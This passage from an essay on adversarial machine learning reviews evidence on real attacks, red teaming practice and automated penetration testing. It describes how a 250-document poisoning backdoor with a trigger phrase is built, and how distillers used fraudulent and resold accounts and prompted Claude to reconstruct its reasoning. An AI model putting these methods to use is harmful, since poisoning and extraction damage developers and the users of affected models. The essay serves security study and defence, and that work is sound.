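Later studies offer better evidence than the Black Hat figures on whether real attackers use the methods in research papers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for adversarial examples among web pages that a commercial phishing detector had trouble classifying. In July 2022 the detector sent 9,174 such pages to human analysts. Two of the authors went through about half of them, stopping when they had 100 possible adversarial examples. The tricks were simple: blurred or stretched logos, cropped images, misspellings such as "Passwrd", or no logo at all. They had little in common with gradient-based attacks, although the authors concede they can't be certain how the phishers made the pages.

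The sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A page confidently classified as benign would never have reached the analysts, and a good gradient-based attack would aim for that result. The study shows that simple tricks are in use and sometimes work, but it can't establish how rare sophisticated ones are.

The same paper's account of spam on Facebook supports the advice to combine signals. The content classifiers that researchers tend to attack are the last of four layers. The others check for automation, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer blocked them, and the first layer stops the rapid queries that many research attacks need.

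Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems, and 27% did not mention costs. Query counts can also be a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning pair used 320 queries but took 42 days. One person working alone used 608 queries but finished in 12 days, which a criminal would probably prefer.

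Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners in 2023 to find out how many companies give outsiders the access that research attacks assume. Each of the six attacks they considered was possible against some respondents' systems. About 35% of respondents described systems open to adversarial examples from an attacker with black-box access, compared with 4% for an attacker who also has the model.

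But research often overestimated the attacker's access. Most of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues counted assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, whereas 72% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to theirs. More than 40% of this group, however, took some of their data from public sources, which an attacker might reach. Most papers on model theft described attacks that needed between 100 and 100,000 queries. Real systems more often allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. The 16% of respondents who set no limit could reduce the risk by setting one.

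These answers are self-reported, come mostly from Europe and North America, and measure exposure to attacks, not how often attacks happen. They support Herbert-Voss's complaint about unrealistic assumptions but don't justify ignoring the attacks, since one that needs only 50 queries would work within many of the limits respondents described.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

In October 2025, poisoning turned out to be easier than assumed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model, regardless of the size of the model or its training data. Davies and Gal's group at Oxford collaborated on the work with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

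According to Anthropic, each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of gibberish (a token is a word or part of one). If the attack works, the model writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. The researchers trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, although the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. If the attack had required poisoning 10% of that data, the attacker would have had to write over 15 million documents.

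The result vindicates the researchers who kept working on poisoning, because almost anyone can put 250 pages online. It is weaker evidence about real attacks, because the experimenters planted the backdoors themselves and the behaviour they triggered was fairly harmless. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models, and earlier work found it harder to plant behaviours such as writing vulnerable code.

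Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, not the number of documents, because someone who could guarantee one page a place could make that page longer. This makes the attack a problem of the data pipeline. Herbert-Voss's allow list would work against it but would exclude most of the open web. A block list would require someone to find the 250 pages first.

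### Copying Claude

Model theft has moved further from theory into practice. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic says the companies collected answers on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, and used them to improve their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This did not require solving equations for Claude's parameters, as Tramèr and colleagues had done with small models.

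The sixteen million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, fewer than 700 each, so a cap on each account would have to be very strict to make a difference. Banning accounts also worked badly, because the companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and another account replaced each one Anthropic banned. Combining signals worked better because, although a single prompt looked harmless, Anthropic could connect accounts through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical requests.

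This is Anthropic's account of its competitors, and the company uses it to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic also acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, so the use of fraudulent accounts is easier to condemn than the copying itself. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

The campaigns continued, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation among the abuses the company had disrupted up to August. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that one campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, over nine times the February total for three companies, and that some attackers bought transcripts of other users' conversations. Grosse and colleagues had called for more research on this kind of theft, in which the attacker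 sees a model's outputs without querying it.

Herbert-Voss's advice about outputs has held up better than his advice about lists. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested in these attacks by around 90–99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the safeguards restrict access to the reasoning that Claude writes out before an answer. This is a much larger version of rounding a score. Its measure, the amount of reasoning text that distillers obtain, is better defined than the 60% from Black Hat, but it doesn't establish how much worse the distillers' models become.

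Researchers had identified model theft a decade earlier, and they were right that hiding outputs would slow it without stopping it. Herbert-Voss was also right that attackers would use the easiest route, which in this case was large-scale fraud.

### When attackers adapt

The main objection to simple defences is that they work only until attackers adjust. Carlini (2021) described tests of 13 more elaborate defences against adversarial examples, published at leading machine learning conferences between 2018 and 2020. All 13 failed when tested by someone who had studied them, with accuracy under attack falling to roughly zero. A rounded score is therefore unlikely to withstand an attacker who has studied it.

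But the attacker in such a test has one target and keeps going until he succeeds. A phisher has thousands of targets and can move on when one becomes difficult, so a modest obstacle may protect a company for years. The distillers are more like the attacker in the test, because they want the abilities of a few leading models and have the means to persist. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

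Bans do little against an attacker like this. If a replacement account costs $5 (an invented price) and lasts for 700 exchanges, banning it adds less than a cent to the cost of each exchange. Restricting Claude's reasoning is more of an obstacle, but distillers already had one way to respond. Months before Anthropic announced the new safeguards, DeepSeek was giving Claude finished answers and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them.

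## Red teaming in industry and automated attackers, 2018–2026

Some defences work only until attackers adapt, so red teams test them by adapting as an attacker would. In 2019 Herbert-Voss told red teams to target whole systems rather than models. Several large companies now test their AI products in roughly this way, but there is little documentary evidence that they got the idea from Herbert-Voss.

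### Who took up the advice

Two people left a written record of his influence. Harang sent readers to the 2019 talk within days of DEF CON, and Hamiel credited Herbert-Voss's Black Hat talk for his own list of defences. Both belonged to the same small community, as Harang had spoken at the AI Village that year and Hamiel was on Black Hat's review board. Their notes show that other specialists valued the talks, but not that any company changed its practice.

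Herbert-Voss helped to found the AI Village, but the speaker biographies for *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team* (Chowdhury, Carson and Cattell, 2023) name Sven Cattell as the founder and say he has run it since 2018. So the Village's later work can't simply be attributed to Herbert-Voss.

Herbert-Voss also co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) with several dozen others. The paper recommended that AI developers run red team exercises and share their best practices and tools. It said these exercises should cover the wider environment in which a system operates, much as he had urged the year before. It also suggested that developers share the cost of a red team, so that smaller organisations could have a good one. Because the paper has so many authors, it is poor evidence of what he himself contributed.

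Others reached similar conclusions from their own work. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, described lessons from a red team exercise at Microsoft. Researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years, yet almost 90% of the organisations in a survey at the time said they weren't equipped to protect their models. In the systems his team attacked, access control and permissions were still the most important protection. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) described the purpose of AI red teaming as emulating real attacks on end-to-end systems, and began with a scheme for describing threat models. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to Ram Shankar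 Siva Kumar and others.

No evidence links Herbert-Voss to any of these three. A shared background is a likelier explanation. Red teams in ordinary network security had always looked for the easiest way into an organisation, and people with that training would naturally bring the habit to machine learning.

Harang is the hardest case to judge. In 2024 he gave a Black Hat talk on behalf of NVIDIA's AI red team. In the abstract, reprinted in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, he wrote that most security research looked either at social harms or at the language model alone, and ignored the applications built around it, where much of the risk lay. His complaint closely resembles the one in the 2019 talk he had recommended. But his team had by then helped to secure dozens of such applications, and he could have learned the same thing from that work.

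Two other abstracts in the collection show why the system around a model matters. Researchers from the security company Wiz ran malicious models on Hugging Face and Replicate, which host other people's models. This gave them access to other customers' private models, datasets and prompts, and enough access to plant backdoors in popular models. Suha Hussain of Trail of Bits, another security company, planted backdoors by exploiting bugs in the tools that read model files. In both cases, an ordinary software weakness made it possible to attack a model without poisoning its training data.

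### Red teaming without an adversary

Meanwhile, the AI Village was helping to give "red teaming" a different meaning. In August 2023, at DEF CON 31, it ran the Generative Red Team challenge, in which visitors prompted language models to get responses their developers didn't want. Seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models, and the White House sent observers.

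Chowdhury and colleagues called it the largest live AI hacking event ever. They wanted to enlarge the community of people who could evaluate language models, which they thought involved far more than tricking a model into breaking its rules. They also argued that one bad answer from a language model isn't a bug in the way that one reproducible crash is, because the model's output is partly random and its makers tolerate a small number of mistakes. People would therefore have to change how they hunt for flaws, report them and pay for them.

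If a prompt draws a harmful answer 2% of the time, a tester has to send it about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The organisers of the second challenge, in 2024, took account of this. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, participants tested a single model and had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad output. The organisers defined a flaw as a serious departure from the model card, which describes how the model should behave.

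Cattell, who had helped organise the 2023 event, came to think its name was wrong. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, also reprinted by tl;dr sec, he complained about a wave of "AI red teamers" who didn't know the field's history. Some worked on brand safety, making it harder for a model to say bad things, and others tested for bias. He wrote that neither was really red teaming because "there isn't an adversary".

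An adversary changes what counts as a good result. If customers get a harmful answer by accident, halving the failure rate from 2% to 1% halves the harm. But an attacker who needs the answer only once will send the prompt 300 times instead of 150, which a script can do in minutes unless the operator notices. A test that reports only the failure rate therefore omits whether an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, which the operator also needs to know.

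Cattell's objection goes a little too far if it excludes all work on offensive output. The trolls who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay were adversaries who wanted offensive output. In his slides, Hamiel listed "lulz", or amusement, among attackers' motives and warned security teams not to underestimate it. Whether a test has an adversary depends on who might want the output, so the same prompt could belong to a bias audit or a red team exercise.

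CSET found that by 2024 people at DEF CON mostly used "AI red-teaming" in its newer sense of prompting a language model, although those from cybersecurity still associated "red-teaming" with breaking into networks. It considered both kinds of test important but said neither could replace the other, since they assess different things and need different expertise. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request for customers' records would pass a prompt test even if the database behind it were open to the internet. A network test would reveal the open database, but it would pass a well-guarded server running a model that explains how to commit a crime.

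The term "red teaming" is ambiguous enough that a company can truthfully announce it has red-teamed a model when nobody has tried to break into the servers. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent exercises and the research literature and found that basic questions about the term's meaning remained open. They accepted red teaming as a broad label for useful work, but thought that presenting it as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater".

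Herbert-Voss has worked on both kinds of testing. Black Hat's 2026 speaker biography credits him with leading the red team engagements for the releases of GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. His company does the older kind of testing.

### RunSybil

Herbert-Voss says he left OpenAI because of the limits of policing API use. According to TBPN Digest's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave that March, he built the company's first system for checking that API customers obeyed its terms. In an anonymised review, he came across a request to lock a file system and could not tell from it whether the user was a student or someone writing ransomware. Blocking bad actors one at a time seemed to him like whack-a-mole, and he thought OpenAI had no credible answer to what would happen when such people got powerful models.

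If a provider can't tell attackers from students, defenders have to assume that attackers will have the models too. RunSybil helps companies find their weaknesses first with Sybil, a system of AI agents that carries out penetration tests, authorised attempts to break into live systems. Goldman reports that Sybil runs continuously, explores an application as a hacker would, chains weaknesses together, and tests authentication boundaries, the points where software should check who is making a request.

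Chaining matters because weaknesses that might each be low priority for repair when reported separately can be serious together. Suppose an online shop has a forgotten page that lists customers' account numbers, which are of little use alone. The shop's API returns an invoice to any logged-in user who supplies an account number, because its developers assumed customers would know only their own. A tester who finds both weaknesses can log in as an ordinary customer and download everyone's invoices.

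Tools that read source code can miss such problems, particularly when the fault is in the live system's configuration. According to TBPN Digest, Herbert-Voss compares code analysis to studying dinosaur bones, which preserve the animal's structure but not its muscles, feathers or behaviour. He says that most scanners miss authentication bugs and that RunSybil has repeatedly found decade-old ones.

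Reading the code can reveal flaws that outside testing would miss. Testers working from outside find only the behaviour they trigger, and they are unlikely to guess a secret phrase that unlocks a hidden account. RunSybil seems to accept this. According to API Evangelist, an online directory, it tests without source code by default but also offers tests that use the code, and can run a targeted test whenever a customer's developers submit a change.

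Penetration testing also suits automation better than much prompt testing does. CSET points out that a framework for sending prompts can't determine what should count as a failure, and judges at the 2024 challenge worked all weekend to assess the reports by hand. Failure is easier to define for the shop, where it means that one customer has obtained another's invoice. An agent can check whether this has happened and, if not, try something else.

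There is some evidence for the general approach from outside RunSybil. Jay Chen and Ravid Mazon of Palo Alto Networks, whose chief executive has since invested in RunSybil, described a tool called BOLABuster in a 2024 talk listed by tl;dr sec. It uses a language model to look for places where an API hands over data without checking that the user is entitled to it, which is the shop's second weakness. The model works out how the parts of an application depend on one another, writes test cases and interprets the results. The researchers submitted 15 vulnerabilities in a single open-source project, and said the tool needed less than 1% of the requests that leading fuzzers use. (A fuzzer bombards a program with random or malformed input to see what breaks.)

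The evidence about Sybil itself comes mainly from the company that sells it. SiliconANGLE's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security with AI agents* (2026) reports the company's claim that Sybil produces 90% fewer false positives than standard scanners. If a scanner raises 1,000 alerts and 50 are real, a 90% cut leaves 95 false alarms beside the 50 real ones. That would save a security team much work, although about two-thirds of the alerts would still be false. The figure does not measure how many real flaws Sybil misses, which matters because a tool can reduce false alarms by reporting less.

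RunSybil says its customers have found critical flaws that penetration testers and bug bounty hunters (freelancers whom companies reward for reporting vulnerabilities) had repeatedly missed. This is plausible, but a tool used after other testers gets credit for the flaws they missed, and nobody counts the flaws they found that it would have missed. A fairer test would be to hide known flaws in a realistic application, give Sybil and a human team the same access and budget, and publish what each found.

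Herbert-Voss has a commercial reason to criticize other methods. TBPN Digest reports that large customers want RunSybil to replace their bug bounties entirely. He told SiliconANGLE that existing approaches "miss huge chunks of your actual attack surface", meaning the places where an attacker might get in. Bounty hunters tend to go for easy finds and quick payouts, but they are numerous and search in different ways, and a company that replaces them with a single system loses that variety.

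### When attackers have agents too

On 24 April 2026 Herbert-Voss gave a keynote at Black Hat Asia in Singapore. Black Hat had announced that he would explain why testing at fixed points in time was obsolete now that attacks could run continuously without human intervention. SiliconANGLE notes that most companies commission a penetration test only once or twice a year.

daily.dev's *Parsing Agentic Offensive Security's Existential Threat*, a summary of a report on the keynote, gives a figure that helps to explain the argument: the time from a bug to a working exploit fell from five months in 2023 to ten hours in 2026. Imagine a company that tests once a year and introduces a serious flaw at some random moment between tests. If attackers need five months to exploit it, the next test comes first about 42% of the time. If they need ten hours, it comes first about once in 900 times. To win even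 half of these races, the company would have to test every 20 hours. This assumes that attackers start work as soon as the flaw appears, that every test finds it and that the company repairs it at once. Real attackers are usually slower to notice, but so are real repair teams.

This makes his 2019 advice more valuable. A red team could always have tested every way into a large system, but few companies would have paid human rates for that every day. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that defenders need offensive agents to predict which vulnerabilities attackers are most likely to exploit under realistic constraints. In effect, the agent serves as a threat model by showing which attacks are practical against a particular system.

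However, RunSybil automates only part of what he recommended. In 2019 he wanted red teams to target the data pipeline. According to press reports, Sybil tests running applications, so it works mostly at the customer's end. An outside tester might break into a server that holds training data but would be unlikely to notice that somebody had added 250 poisoned documents a year earlier.

Cheap automation also weakens one of Herbert-Voss's reasons for setting research attacks aside. The winners of the phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues studied took 42 days, probably too long for a criminal. If an agent can do most of that work overnight, the objection may no longer apply. Defenders need to reconsider any attack they left out of a threat model in 2020 because it took too much skilled labour.

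The approach remains useful even if particular judgements have dated, because automation makes only some parts of an attack easier. An agent still needs access to the target and faces query limits, and each failed attempt gives the defender another chance to notice it. An adversarial example that requires the model's weights remains impractical for an attacker who can't get them, however much of the work he can automate. Threat models therefore need to give less weight to the attacker's skill and more to access, query limits and the risk of detection.

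So far, attackers seem to have used the new tools mostly for familiar kinds of attack. Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up the work of both attackers and defenders without replacing the attack paths that defenders already knew. In one body of research it covered, identity or privilege played a part in 75% of completed investigations. That fits Anderson's emphasis on access control and Sybil's focus on authentication. It is also unsurprising at an early stage, since attackers have little reason to try harder methods while the easy ones work.

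Herbert-Voss expects defenders to end up stronger. DigitalToday, relaying The Register's report of the keynote, says he predicted that economic pressures, including the cost of computing, would push security teams to adopt AI. He also argued that they didn't need the most advanced model. Because each model catches different flaws, he said, several open-source models working together could match Anthropic's Mythos, then the leading model for finding vulnerabilities.

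Three models that each find half the flaws in a program will together find 87.5% of them if their misses are independent, but if they all miss the same flaws, the second and third add nothing. Using more models also produces more false alarms. Herbert-Voss acknowledged this problem, saying that human experts would still have to tune the models and judge their reports. This is slightly at odds with RunSybil's promise of tests without humans in the loop, although a successful break-in is better proof of a flaw than a suspected bug.

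The evidence for open models was also weaker than it first appeared. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a study by AISLE, a security company, in which cheaper open models identified vulnerabilities that Mythos had discovered. But the researchers told the models which parts of the code to examine, described the vulnerability and gave hints about the type of bug. Without such help, much of the work is finding the right few lines in an entire operating system. A well-designed combination of models might do that searching itself, as Herbert-Voss proposed, but AISLE's result doesn't show that it can.

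His optimism also depends on how quickly companies can fix the flaws their tools find. One automated system in Virtualization Review's roundup confirmed 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects in two months, and 99.4% of them were new. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) had warned that defenders could no longer count on having time to patch a vulnerability after it became known. Herbert-Voss has met this problem at his own company, RunSybil. TBPN Digest reports that he places its engineers inside client companies partly because security teams fear the software will replace them and because other departments see security as an obstacle to shipping their products.
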